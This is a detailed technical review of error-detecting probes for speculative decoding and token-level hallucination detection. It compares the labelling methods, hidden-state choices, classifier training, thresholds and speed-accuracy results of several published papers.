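Yoon and colleagues argue that it is best to judge a swap with the target model, because speculative decoding aims to preserve that model's output. They point out that answer checking accepts a token with a different meaning as long as the final answer doesn't change. They expect a probe trained on labels from answer checking to be less reliable on unfamiliar text. In their experiments, SelfJudge's probe lost less quality than AutoJudge's on average across mathematics, general knowledge and news summaries.

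That result doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method. SelfJudge's probe had more than four times as many training labels as AutoJudge's, including labels on general instructions. A fairer test would be to label the same GSM8K and LiveCodeBench swaps with both methods and train one probe on each set of labels.

### Asking a language model to compare two responses

Garipov and colleagues extended AutoJudge to open-ended tasks by replacing the answer check with a language model. After each swap, the target model finishes the response as usual. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then rates the new response against the current one on a five-point scale, from much worse to much better. The swapped token counts as critical if the new response is worse. An earlier judge model often changed its verdict between runs, so the team switched to a stronger one, ran it three times and took the majority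 vote.

They tried this on two tasks, with Llama-1B drafting for Llama-8B. For question answering, they labelled responses to 500 trivia questions, which the models had to answer from memory in about a sentence. For creative writing, they used 150 requests for poems, imaginary dialogues and similar texts. The resulting probe beat the baseline on question answering but not on creative writing, where the judge labelled over 70% of the mismatches non-equivalent. A probe that has to reject that many tokens can hardly speed up generation.

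The team attributes the high rate to the subjectivity of creative writing, which makes the judge's verdicts noisy. But noise can't be the only cause, because the new response would have lost at most half the time if the judge had chosen at random.

The search itself may be one cause, because it keeps a new response only if the judge rates it at least as good as the current one. The current response therefore gradually comes to match the judge's preferences and becomes harder to beat. Judge models may also favour the response in a particular position, and the team doesn't describe alternating the order. Finally, some of the draft model's words may have led to worse writing.

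The wording of the question to the judge may matter even more. As an extra baseline, Yoon and colleagues had a language model decide whether the responses before and after a swap had the same meaning. Their counts suggest it found a difference for only about 2% of the swaps in Dolly15k. The table compares this with the other labelling methods for Llama-8B.

| Method | Text | Mismatches labelled as errors |
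|---|---|---|
| Final answer (Garipov and colleagues) | GSM8K | about 20% |
| Likelihood (Yoon and colleagues) | GSM8K, LiveCodeBench and Dolly15k | 39% |
| Judge asked whether the meaning is the same (Yoon and colleagues) | Dolly15k | about 2% |
| Judge asked which response is better (Garipov and colleagues) | Creative writing | over 70% |

The texts differ, so the method doesn't explain the whole gap. But both judges labelled open-ended writing, and neither set of labels is much use for training. With a pair of Qwen models, the judge that was asked about meaning apparently found a difference in only 10 of about 31,000 swaps. A probe trained on those labels would learn to accept almost anything in that kind of text.

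Neither team reports checking its judge's labels against human ones or how much compute the judging took. Each label needs a full continuation from the target model and at least one call to the judge, so it must take more compute than an ordinary AutoJudge label on a response of the same length.

### Having several models mark the mistakes

A language model can also read a finished response and mark its mistakes directly, as a human annotator would. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a labelling system of this kind called TokenHD. They use "hallucination" broadly, to include faulty reasoning as well as invented facts. The system works as follows:

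1. GPT-4o-mini writes two solutions to each mathematics problem.
2. Four other models, the critics, each read a solution several times and copy out every passage that contains an error.
3. The software finds each copied passage in the solution. Only 64% of the passages match the original exactly, because the critics often change the formatting of formulas or paragraph breaks. OpenAI's o4-mini then looks for the intended passage in up to three rounds, which raises the share to 98%.
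4. Every token that overlaps a marked passage gets a 1, and all others get a 0. The software averages these values over each critic's readings.
5. A weighted average combines the four critics into one score per token.

The weights are about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1, 0.09 for QwQ-32B and almost zero for the smallest critic. If o4-mini marks a token in every reading, GPT-4.1 marks it in half of its readings, and the others never mark it, the token's score is 0.60 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.75.

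Min and colleagues weighted the four critics to match labels from GPT-5 and o3, which they considered more reliable but too expensive for the whole training set. On solutions with errors, the weighted labels reached an F1 score of 78 out of 100 against those reference labels, compared with 60 for equal weights.

The human check is less direct. Raters gave the reference labels an average of 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science, and 4.55 for programming. They could see the labels while rating them, and another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, helped them, so people marking the solutions independently might have agreed less with the labels. The raters didn't assess the critics' labels, which are the ones used for training. The team doesn't report the cost in money or hours.

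An error label in TokenHD means that the token belongs to a passage with a mistake, whether or not the final answer is correct. TokenHD uses the final answer only for filtering. It discards a solution if the final answer is wrong but the critics found no error, since they must have missed something. About 49,000 solutions remained after all the filtering.

The labels are less precise than true token-level labels, because the prompt asks the critics for complete passages and tells them not to extract only symbols or formulas. In the potato problem, a critic would probably mark all of "6500 − 150 = 6450 kg are left", including the correct "6500". A model that reads from left to right processes "6500" before the wrong result appears, so the label on "6500" would be mostly noise for an error probe.

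The rule for errors caused by earlier errors is also unclear. One part of the rubric requires human annotators to mark both errors, while another requires them to mark the later step only if it adds an independent mistake. The "129 bags" that follows from 6450 kg is an error under the first rule but not under the second, and the critics' prompt doesn't cover this case.

Min and colleagues used the labels to fine-tune separate detector models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The same labels could also train an error probe, since running the solutions through any open model produces the hidden states it needs.

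### Checking names and dates with a web search

An annotating model may not know enough to find the factual errors in a long response. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) therefore used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search. Several open models first wrote long responses about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and research literature, with instructions to include as many specific details as possible. Claude then picked out the entities, such as names, places, dates, quantities and citations, and searched for evidence on each one.

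Claude labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The team counts the last two as hallucinated, so a true but obscure fact can count as an error if Claude couldn't confirm it. An entity also has to be right in its context, so the name of a real person is an error if that person had nothing to do with the event described.

Such errors are hard to assign to particular tokens. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy is real and the year is plausible on its own, but the claim as a whole may be false. Claude often marked the whole phrase in these cases. The median span was 5 tokens long.

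The annotator also occasionally returned a verdict on a sentence that was not in the response. The team discarded any span that didn't match the response exactly, which removes these cases but doesn't correct a wrong verdict on a real span.

Obeso and colleagues tested the labels in two ways. In the first, human verdicts agreed with Claude's on 84% of 50 spans. With so few spans, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. The test also covered only spans that Claude had picked out, so it can't reveal errors that Claude overlooked.

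For the second test, the team had a language model reword 100 Wikipedia passages and insert 904 factual errors. Claude found 729 (81%), but it also flagged 16% of the correct entities. It missed the other 175 errors only because it had not picked them out for checking, and it never labelled an inserted error as supported. The team suspects that real responses are harder to check than Wikipedia text.

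The false alarms matter because most entities are usually correct. Suppose that one entity in five is false and that Claude picks out true and false entities equally often. Out of 100 entities, it would label all 20 false ones as errors, along with about 13 of the 80 true ones, so nearly four in ten of its error labels would be on correct facts.

Labelling one response of one to two thousand tokens cost about $0.70 and took 45 seconds. At that rate, labelling the roughly 22,000 long training responses from the study's five models comes to roughly $15,000. That is probably far more than the hand-labelled dataset for Judge Decoding cost, but the labels cover much more text.

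Other teams can avoid the expense by reusing the labels, which are public. Liang and Wang (2025) used them in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* to train a small neural network instead of a linear probe. The labels also work across models. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well with responses from Llama-8B as with Mistral's own. Labels for critical tokens may transfer less well, because they depend on the target model.

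### False statements and wrong answers

A model can make a false statement and still give the right final answer. Asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it might reply that the tower opened in 1899 and stands in Paris. The city is right, but the tower opened in 1889. Labelling with web search would mark "1899" as an error, while AutoJudge would label it harmless if the target model still answered "Paris".

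The two kinds of error coincide when the answer is a name or a date. Obeso and colleagues also trained some of their probes on short trivia answers, where they labelled only the words that gave the answer. They sampled five answers to each question, compared them with the known answer, and kept only questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. A biography has no separate final answer, so a false date in it is an error in the result.

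One experiment suggests that a probe trained on false entities also responds to wrong answers. Obeso and colleagues applied their probes, which had not been trained on mathematics, to solutions for 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. They tested whether the highest token score in each solution predicted a wrong final answer. The linear probe on Llama-70B reached an AUC of 0.86, meaning that a random wrong solution scored higher than a random correct one 86% of the time.

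This doesn't show that the highest-scoring token caused the wrong answer, because the test uses one score per solution, regardless of where it occurred. Length could also explain part of the result. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, and the maximum over more tokens is higher on average even if the scores are random. The team doesn't report a comparison of solutions of equal length.

A more direct test would apply the same probe to the GSM8K mismatches that AutoJudge labelled. If the probe gave critical tokens higher scores than harmless ones, labels for false statements could partly replace the search in speculative decoding. If it didn't, a team would need both answer-based labels to speed up generation and factual labels to warn users about false claims.

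## Choosing hidden states and training the classifier

Training an error probe is quick once the tokens have labels, and most of the decisions concern its input. Garipov and colleagues compared the most options, using the mismatches their search had labelled in GSM8K's training problems. They trained each version on 90% of the problems and measured its AUC on the rest, which is how often it scored a random error token above a random harmless one.

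### Before or after the model reads the token

A probe can use the hidden state that predicted a token or the one the model computes after reading it. Garipov and colleagues found that the state computed after reading the token gives a substantially more accurate classifier.

The likely reason is that the target model's earlier hidden state is the same whatever token the draft model proposes. After "2 dogs have", a probe on that state has to give "four" and "2" the same score. The probe can learn that a number comes next and that mismatches in numbers often matter, but not whether the proposed number is wrong. Once the target model has processed the token, its hidden states differ between the two cases.

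In the comparison, the probe received both models' states. Under greedy decoding, the draft model's earlier state determines which token it proposes, but a weighted sum can't easily recover which of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens that was.

The team also tried having the models process the target model's preferred token instead of the draft token. This too worked much better than using the earlier state, and using both tokens worked slightly better than using either alone. However, the team uses only the draft token, because the target model's preferred token is known only after the checking pass, and processing it would take another pass of the large model.

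The last token of a draft needs special handling because the target model can check it without computing its hidden state. The prediction for each token comes from the position before it, so the model only has to read the first W − 1 tokens to check W. The software can either include the last token in the parallel pass or, if it is a mismatch, reject it without using the probe. Garipov and colleagues found the downside negligible either way. With the 64-token drafts in their main experiments, automatic rejection affects at most one token in 64.

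Many versions of speculative decoding sample an extra token when the target model accepts the whole draft, so the target model already processes the last draft token. The draft model hasn't processed that token, so a probe that uses both models' hidden states needs one more step from the draft model.

### Draft model, target model or both

The target model's states alone gave much better results than the draft model's alone. Concatenating the two worked best, but raised AUC by less than one percentage point over the target model's states alone.

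The draft model is probably a poor judge of its own tokens. Under greedy decoding, every draft token is its first choice, so its hidden states contain little sign of an error. It is also the weaker model and may lack the knowledge to detect the error.

Garipov and colleagues use hidden states from both the draft and target models in their main experiments, since speculative decoding computes both anyway. Their version for the serving software vLLM uses only the target model's states, which is simpler. They also use only the target model's states with EAGLE-2, which drafts with a small add-on to the target model and so has no separate draft model. Yoon and colleagues and Bachmann and colleagues also use only the target model's states.

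Training can change what the draft model's hidden states contain. *Verification-Aware Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) attaches a single-layer classifier to the draft model's last hidden states and trains it to predict whether the standard rule will accept each token. The classifier's loss also updates the draft model, which pushes its hidden states towards features that determine agreement with the target model. The classifier is discarded after training, so it adds no computation at inference. It predicts agreement rather than correctness, but the same approach might make draft states more useful to an error probe. This would mean training the draft model, though, and one of the main conveniences of probes is that the model can stay frozen.

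### Which layer

Bachmann and colleagues tried hidden states from several layers of the target model. Deep layers worked best, with insignificant differences between them, and very shallow layers were clearly worse. They chose the last layer for simplicity and took its hidden state just before the model rescales it and computes next-token probabilities.

Similar results from neighbouring layers are expected, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so most of the content carries over. The last layer has a practical advantage because a linear probe there can run as one extra row of the matrix used to compute the next-token probabilities.

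Later work on related probes also tends to use deep layers, though not always the last. *HSRM* (2026), which scores complete solutions to pick the best of several, uses the final layer by default. It takes hidden states only from the ends of reasoning steps, such as at paragraph breaks.

Liang and Wang use probes to detect false names, dates and similar details. By default, they place the probes 95% of the way through the model. They also searched automatically for the best layer, and report layer 22 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 29 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so its best layer would be about two thirds of the way up. But Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so either the count includes the input to the first layer, which would make 29 the last layer, or the two labels are swapped. If they are swapped, the best layers are layer 22 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B and layer 29 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B.

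The search also tried only about eight layers per model, and its objective included an estimate of how much the probe would disturb the language model's predictions. It therefore doesn't establish which layer is best for detection alone.

A team can avoid this kind of search, because one parallel pass produces the hidden states of every layer. For Llama-8B and 130,000 tokens, the hidden states take up about 1 gigabyte per layer at 16-bit precision, or 34 gigabytes for all 32 layers. Training a linear probe on each layer then takes little compute. The team should measure the final accuracy on data it didn't use to choose the layer, since the best of 32 results is partly luck.

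An error probe could also combine several layers. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), from Qualcomm AI Research, reports that hidden states from different layers often contain complementary information. Its method chooses target-model layers for speculative decoding methods that use several at once. It looks for layers that are individually informative but not too similar to each other, because trying every combination quickly becomes impractical (there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32). An error probe could use the same method, but the small gain from adding a whole second model's states suggests that extra inputs may not help much.

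### Linear classifier or neural network

The four trained probes for speculative decoding differ mostly in their training data:

| | Bachmann and colleagues | Garipov and colleagues (GSM8K) | Yoon and colleagues (Llama-8B) | Ziashahabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Linear | Linear | Linear | Small neural network |
| Hidden states | Target | Draft and target | Target | Target |
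| Labelled tokens | 30,000 | 130,000 | 69,432 | 32,619 |
| Harmless tokens per error | 20 | 4 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Weighted loss | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

Bachmann and colleagues also tried multi-layer neural networks and shallow versions of the Transformer, the type of network that language models use, but the linear classifier worked best. It has about 16,400 parameters for Llama-405B, one for each number in the hidden state, and half as many for Llama-70B. Training took less than an hour and a half, using the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.1 and batches of 128 tokens.

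Even this simple classifier can overfit. Cover's theorem implies that a linear classifier with 16,384 weights can almost certainly separate 30,000 randomly labelled points perfectly, provided the points have no special alignment. A perfect score on the training data would therefore not show that the classifier had learned to predict errors. Weight decay limits overfitting by shrinking the weights, and early stopping limits it by ending training when results on separate data stop improving. A larger classifier could memorise the training data even more easily, which may be why the more complex ones didn't help.

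Garipov and colleagues had more data and fewer weights. With Llama-1B and Llama-8B, the joined hidden states have 2,048 + 4,096 = 6,144 numbers, or about one weight for every 21 labelled tokens. They compared three classifiers:

- Logistic regression, the linear classifier they adopted.
- A random forest, which averages 128 decision trees.
- A neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. On 6,144 inputs it has about 787,000 parameters.

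The neural network did about as well as logistic regression. The random forest overfitted more than either. The team expects that complex classifiers could match or beat logistic regression with a much larger training set, but didn't test this.

Logistic regression in their software minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the losses on all tokens)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A small C means a strong penalty on large weights. Garipov and colleagues tried values from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ and used 10⁻⁴ for one pair of models. Yoon and colleagues searched from 100 down to 0.001, so their range doesn't include that value. This probably cost them little, because the choice of C hardly affected AutoJudge's AUC, but a new project should search the wider range.

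Speed is a weak reason to choose a linear probe over a small neural network. Yoon and colleagues timed one part of their system at 7.5 seconds, of which the linear probe took 0.02 seconds, so even a probe several times slower would add little to that time.

Ziashahabi and colleagues did choose a neural network, and added two inputs to the target model's hidden state h. One is p, the probability that the target model gives the draft token. The other is the entropy H of the target model's prediction, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible:

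H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), summed over every token x in the vocabulary

The network processes the hidden state and the two extra numbers separately, then joins the results:

u = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

v = ReLU(W₂[H, p] + b₂)

output = W₄ ReLU(W₃[u, v] + b₃) + b₄

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the W's and b's are the parameters that training adjusts. The classifier outputs two scores, which the software converts into probabilities for "pivot" and "not a pivot".

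The extra inputs make sense because both come from the prediction made before the target model read the token, and a hidden state taken after reading may not preserve them in an easily usable form. The network reached an AUC of 0.865, but the team didn't test it without the extra inputs or against a linear probe, so the result doesn't show whether the extra inputs helped or whether the network did better than a linear probe would have.

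The strongest reported case for a neural network comes from Liang and Wang. They measured how many false tokens each probe caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones:

| Test data | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 68.9% | 70.2% |
| LongFact, augmented | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 17.3% | 68.9% |

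The gains are small except on TriviaQA, where the linear probe did little better than chance. In the results table, the AUC and accuracy columns are identical to four decimal places for both probes on all four datasets. These are different measures, so one column is probably a copy of the other. A large gain on one dataset, in a table with an apparent error, is weak evidence against the linear probe. It is sensible to start with logistic regression and keep a neural network only if it does better on unseen problems.

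### Rare errors and the weighted loss

When errors are rare, a probe can have high accuracy without detecting any of them. With 20 harmless tokens per error, a probe that never flags a token is right about 95% of the time.

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a probe for giving the correct label a low probability. A weighted version counts errors more heavily. Let y be 1 for an error token and 0 for a harmless one, let p now be the probe's predicted probability of an error, and let a be the weight on errors. The loss for one token is

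loss = −[a · y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

With a = 1, this is the ordinary loss. To see what the weight does, take a group of tokens that the probe can't tell apart, and suppose that a share r of them are errors. The prediction that minimises the group's total loss is

p = ar / (ar + 1 − r)

Without extra weight, this is r. The probe then flags the group at a threshold of 0.5 only if more than half of its tokens are errors. With a = 20, it flags the group if more than 1 in 21 are errors, which is the average error rate in a dataset with 20 harmless tokens per error.

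In an invented example with 2,000 harmless tokens and 100 errors, the probe can sort the tokens into a suspicious group and an ordinary group, but can't distinguish the tokens within each group.

| | Suspicious group | Ordinary group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless tokens | 320 | 1,680 |
| Predicted chance of an error, a = 1 | 20% | 1.2% |
| Predicted chance of an error, a = 20 | 83% | 19% |

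At a threshold of 0.5, the unweighted probe flags nothing, so it misses all 100 errors, but its accuracy is still 95.2%. The weighted probe flags the suspicious group, catching 80 errors with 320 false alarms. It is far more useful, although its accuracy is only 83.8%.

Both probes rank the suspicious group above the ordinary one, so their AUC is the same. Lowering the unweighted probe's threshold to 1/21 would make its decisions match the weighted probe's. In practice, weighting the loss and lowering the threshold aren't quite equivalent, because a linear probe can't fit every group separately and the weight affects which tokens it fits best. But a team that tunes the threshold, as Garipov and colleagues do, has less need for a weighted loss than Bachmann and colleagues, who leave the threshold at 0.5.

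Liang and Wang use focal loss, which also reduces the influence of tokens that the probe already classifies well. In its usual form, it multiplies each token's loss by (1 − q)², where q is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. A harmless token with q = 0.95 then contributes 1/400 of its ordinary loss, while a difficult token with q = 0.3 contributes about half.

When they removed the focal loss from their training objective, AUC fell by 0.37, far more than when they removed any other part. They attribute the drop largely to class imbalance, but the focal loss is also the part that teaches the probe to classify individual tokens. If they removed it without putting an ordinary loss in its place, the experiment shows only that the probe needs token labels. Replacing it with plain cross-entropy would be a fair test of whether the probe needs focal loss in particular.

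### Keeping related tokens together when splitting the data

A probe should be tested on problems it wasn't trained on, so all the tokens from one problem must go in either the training data or the test data. Tokens from the same response share most of their preceding text, and their hidden states can contain the same names, numbers and topic. If the problem about Adlai's animals were split between the two sets, a probe could learn that tokens in that problem are often errors and appear to detect errors in its test tokens, which wouldn't help on a new problem.

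Splitting tokens at random almost guarantees such overlap. If a problem has five labelled tokens and 80% of all tokens go into training, then for any test token, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%.

Garipov and colleagues avoid this by splitting GSM8K by whole problems and LiveCodeBench by task. Ziashahabi and colleagues report an 80/20 split but don't mention grouping tokens by problem. If they split individual tokens, their AUC of 0.865 is probably too high. They also choose the network version with the lowest validation loss but don't describe a validation set separate from the test set. Choosing it on the test set could inflate the AUC a little more. Their results on the benchmarks' own test problems don't have the same weakness.

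When a dataset has several answers to each question, as the one used in Judge Decoding does, all the answers to a question should go in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the probe could score better on the test data because it had seen the same questions in training.

### Hidden states that differ between training and use

A model can compute different hidden states for the same text depending on whether it generates the text token by token or processes the finished text in one parallel pass. Garipov and colleagues found differences of up to 10% at half precision (16 bits per number), but didn't have this problem at full precision (32 bits).

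They attribute the difference to rounding, because the two kinds of pass add the same numbers in a different order. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format they used, the next representable numbers after 256 are 258 and 260. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Real hardware often keeps extra digits during a sum, so the individual errors are usually smaller, but they build up from layer to layer.

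AutoJudge is especially exposed because labelling and use run the models in opposite ways:

| | Target model | Draft model |
|---|---|---|
| During the labelling search | Token by token | In parallel |
| During speculative decoding | In parallel | Token by token |

If the team saves hidden states during the search, both halves of the probe's input may differ from what it receives in speculative decoding. The probe can then do worse there than its AUC on the saved data suggests.

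Garipov and colleagues consider the most practical remedy to be recomputing the target model's hidden states for training in a parallel pass over the draft tokens and leaving out the draft model's states. The target model then processes tokens in parallel in both training and use. Dropping the draft model's states lowers AUC by less than a point. Running everything at full precision would also work, but it doubles the memory the models need.

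If the labelling software saves text and labels instead of hidden states, researchers can later extract hidden states from another layer without new labelling. Ziashahabi and colleagues save their data this way and extract the features afterwards.

A probe that monitors a model's own writing should instead be trained on hidden states from token-by-token generation, since those are the states it will read in use. *HSRM*, for example, reads the hidden states that the model produces as it generates each solution. Other settings that affect rounding should also be the same in training and in use. Bachmann and colleagues ran their target models with weights compressed to 8 bits, so a probe for that setup should be trained on hidden states from the compressed model.

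## Setting the threshold and measuring the effect

The threshold on a probe's output determines how many errors get into the answer and how much time the probe saves.

### Combining the probe with the standard rule

With all four trained probes for speculative decoding, a draft token is kept if either the probe or the standard rule accepts it, and the accepted run ends at the first token that both reject. Garipov and colleagues run the probe only on tokens that the standard rule would reject. Bachmann and colleagues apply both to the whole draft and then combine the decisions, which has the same effect.

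Under greedy decoding, requiring both the standard rule and the probe to accept a token would gain nothing. The standard rule then accepts a token only if it is the target model's first choice. If the algorithm rejected that token because of the probe, the target model would write the same token again, wasting a pass.

The argument is weaker with random sampling, because the standard rule can accept a token that is not the target model's first choice. The earlier example with tokens A, B and C showed that accuracy can then fall even with a perfect probe.

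The probe can't replace the standard rule. When Yoon and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, with Llama-1B drafting for Llama-8B, the accepted length was 9.1 with the standard rule, 2.1 with the probe alone and 11.3 with both. They had trained the probe only on mismatches and set it to reject tokens in uncertain cases, so on its own it also rejects many tokens on which the two models agree.

In *DIVERSED*, a small network takes both models' hidden states and outputs a weight w between 0 and 1 rather than a yes-or-no verdict. The algorithm then applies the standard rule to the blend w · p(x) + (1 − w) · q(x) instead of p(x). If the draft model gives "times" a probability q of 0.6 and the target model gives it a probability p of 0.3, the standard rule accepts it half the time. With w = 0.5, the blend is 0.45 and the rule accepts it three quarters of the time. The network learns from whether the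 final answer was correct, so it needs no token labels.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose that a missed error costs M, a false alarm costs F, and the probe gives a token a probability p of being an error. Rejecting the token is the better choice if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and a weighted loss makes them too high. The two mistakes are also hard to measure in the same unit, since a missed error results in a wrong answer and a false alarm wastes a few milliseconds.

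Garipov and colleagues instead aim for a recall of at least 90%. A team can set such a threshold by scoring the critical tokens in its validation data and choosing the score that 90% of them exceed. With 200 critical tokens, the measured recall has a standard error of about two percentage points.

Thresholds from different papers are not comparable. In AutoJudge and in the pivot classifier of Ziashahabi and colleagues, the threshold applies to the probability of an error, so raising it increases the number of accepted tokens. In Judge Decoding it applies to the probability that the token is fine, so raising it reduces the number of accepted tokens. Yoon and colleagues write their rule as Judge Decoding does, but their accepted length rises from 10.6 to 12.5 as the threshold goes from 0.28 to 0.5. Their score must therefore be the probability of an error.

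Ziashahabi and colleagues add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the probe. If the target model gives a token a probability below 0.0001, their algorithm never uses the probe to reverse that token's rejection.

### What a recall of 90% means for a response

In this example, a probe screens 1,000 mismatches with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, so it flags 30% of the harmless tokens. The recall follows Garipov and colleagues' target, and the false-alarm rate is invented. The two columns use the shares of critical tokens that they found on GSM8K and on LiveCodeBench.

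| | 20% critical | 5% critical |
|---|---|---|
| Critical tokens caught | 180 | 45 |
| Critical tokens let through | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless tokens kept | 560 | 665 |
| Harmless tokens rejected | 240 | 285 |
| Share of rejections that were necessary | 43% | 14% |

A GSM8K response has about 17 mismatches. The standard rule would stop at all of them under greedy decoding, and the probe stops at about 7. A perfect probe would stop at 3 to 4 of them.

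Each mismatch also has a 2% chance of being a critical token that the probe lets through. If r is the share of critical tokens, R the recall and n the number of mismatches, and misses are independent, the chance that a response contains at least one such token is

1 − (1 − r(1 − R))^n

For the GSM8K response this is 1 − 0.98^17, or 29%. To bring it down to 5%, the recall would have to be 98.5%.

When 5% of mismatched tokens are critical, the risk per mismatch is a quarter as high, but programs have more mismatches. With 38 per task, the chance of missing at least one critical token is 17%. The probe stops about 13 times where a perfect one would stop twice, so most of the remaining delay comes from false alarms.

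The accuracy losses that Garipov and colleagues measured are much smaller than 29 points, for several likely reasons. Some tokens count as critical only because one continuation happened to go wrong, and accepting them does no harm on average. Others change an answer that was already wrong. Misses probably also cluster in hard problems, where one response may contain several.

### Why AUC does not predict accuracy

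AUC summarises a probe's performance over all thresholds, but the algorithm uses only one. Suppose two probes both have an AUC of 0.80. Each sorts tokens into a suspicious group and an unsuspicious group, and gives all the tokens within a group the same score. Probe A's suspicious group contains 90% of the critical tokens and 30% of the harmless ones. Probe B's contains 65% of the critical tokens and 5% of the harmless ones.

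At a recall of 90%, Probe A flags 30% of the harmless tokens. Probe B reaches that recall only by flagging most of its ordinary group at random, so it flags 73% of the harmless tokens. Of 800 harmless mismatches, A keeps 560 and B about 217. B is the better choice only if a recall of 65% is enough.

AUC also doesn't account for how common critical tokens are or how many mismatches a response contains, although both affect the chance of a wrong answer. It counts every critical token equally, whether the token lowers the chance of success slightly or to zero.

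Ziashahabi and colleagues' classifier has an AUC of 0.865 on labels from GSM8K. They tested it with Qwen3-0.6B drafting for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the AIME24 competition problems and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The percentages in brackets are the share of the target model's lead over the draft model that remains, a measure from *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

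| Threshold | GSM8K | AIME24 | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model alone | 94% | 73% | 70% |
| 0.3 (strictest) | 93.7% (98%) | 69.6% (94%) | 68.3% (91%) |
| 0.5 | 93.4% (97%) | 61.6% (81%) | 68.6% (93%) |
| 0.7 (loosest) | 93% (95%) | 57% (74%) | 64.7% (72%) |
| Draft model alone | 74.2% | 12.5% | 51.1% |

At the loosest threshold, the same probe lowers accuracy by one point on GSM8K and 16 points on AIME24. One reason is that the probe's training problems came from GSM8K. Another is response length, since Qwen3-8B reasons extensively before answering and the team allowed up to 32,000 tokens. If an AIME24 response has 1,000 mismatches, about one fatal miss per 4,000 mismatches is enough to lower accuracy from 73% to 57%.

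This matters for current reasoning models, which also write long responses. Of the four trained probes, only this one has published results on a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, which is small and dates from 2025.

### Accuracy and speed of the four probes

Published speedups use different baselines. Some are measured against plain decoding, in which the target model generates every token itself, and others against standard speculative decoding, which is already faster. A probe's loss of accuracy is worth accepting only if decoding with the probe is faster than standard speculative decoding.

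Bachmann and colleagues report a ninefold speedup for Llama-405B over plain decoding in HuggingFace's library, which is slow. In that library, decoding with their probe was 9.7 times as fast as plain decoding, and standard speculative decoding was 5.3 times as fast. In gpt-fast, an optimised program, the figures were 3.9 and 1.78. The 129 tokens per second reported in their abstract was measured in gpt-fast, so it corresponds to the 3.9-fold speedup.

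The table converts the results to a common baseline, which is standard speculative decoding in the same program. The window is the number of tokens the draft model generates per round.

| Probe | Draft / target | Task | Accuracy without and with the probe | Speed relative to standard speculative decoding | Window without and with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and colleagues | Llama-8B / 405B | Several | Nearly unchanged | 2.2 | 10, 25 |
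| Bachmann and colleagues | Llama-8B / 70B | Several | Nearly unchanged | 1.8 | 10, 25 |
| Garipov and colleagues | Llama-8B / 405B | GSM8K | 96.1% → 93.4% | 1.16 | 14, 20 |
| Garipov and colleagues | Llama-8B / 70B | GSM8K | 92.0% → 89.9% | 1.49 | 8, 32 |
| Garipov and colleagues | Llama-1B / 8B | GSM8K | 83.1% → 80.2% | 1.14 | 8, 10 |
| Ziashahabi and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B / 8B | GSM8K | 94% → 93.4% | 1.48 | 10, 10 |
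| Ziashahabi and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B / 8B | AIME24 | 73% → 61.6% | 1.38 | 10, 10 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Llama-1B / 8B | GSM8K | 80.7% → 80.5% | 1.24 | 20, 20 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Llama-1B / 8B | MMLU | 65.0% → 62.7% | 1.46 | 15, 15 |

For Garipov and colleagues, the accuracy "without" the probe is the result at their strictest threshold, where the probe hardly changes the speed. The rows for Ziashahabi and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Yoon and colleagues had the models reason before answering its questions.

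Judge Decoding reports the best results. With Llama-8B drafting for Llama-405B, the accepted length rose from 6.3 to 19.7 tokens, and accuracy was almost the same as the target model's on all the benchmarks. But the paper shows accuracy only in a bar chart, so readers can't calculate small losses. Part of the gain in accepted length also comes from the longer window of 25 tokens. If tokens pass independently, the standard rule would accept about eight to ten tokens with that window.

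With the same pair of models, AutoJudge achieved a speedup of 1.16 times, compared with 2.2 times for Judge Decoding, and lost more accuracy. The two teams used different programs, tasks and labels, and nobody can run both probes under the same conditions because neither Judge Decoding's data nor its code is available.

AutoJudge helps most when each pass of the target model is slow. Garipov and colleagues also ran Llama-70B on a single GPU that could not hold the model, so the software kept fetching weights from ordinary memory. Standard speculative decoding produced 1.19 tokens per second, while AutoJudge produced 1.9 at 93.4% accuracy, compared with 95.4% at the strictest threshold. The loosest threshold doubled the speed of standard speculative decoding but lowered accuracy to 90.4%. Garipov and colleagues report a maximum loss of 3% in this test, but their table shows a loss of five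 percentage points.

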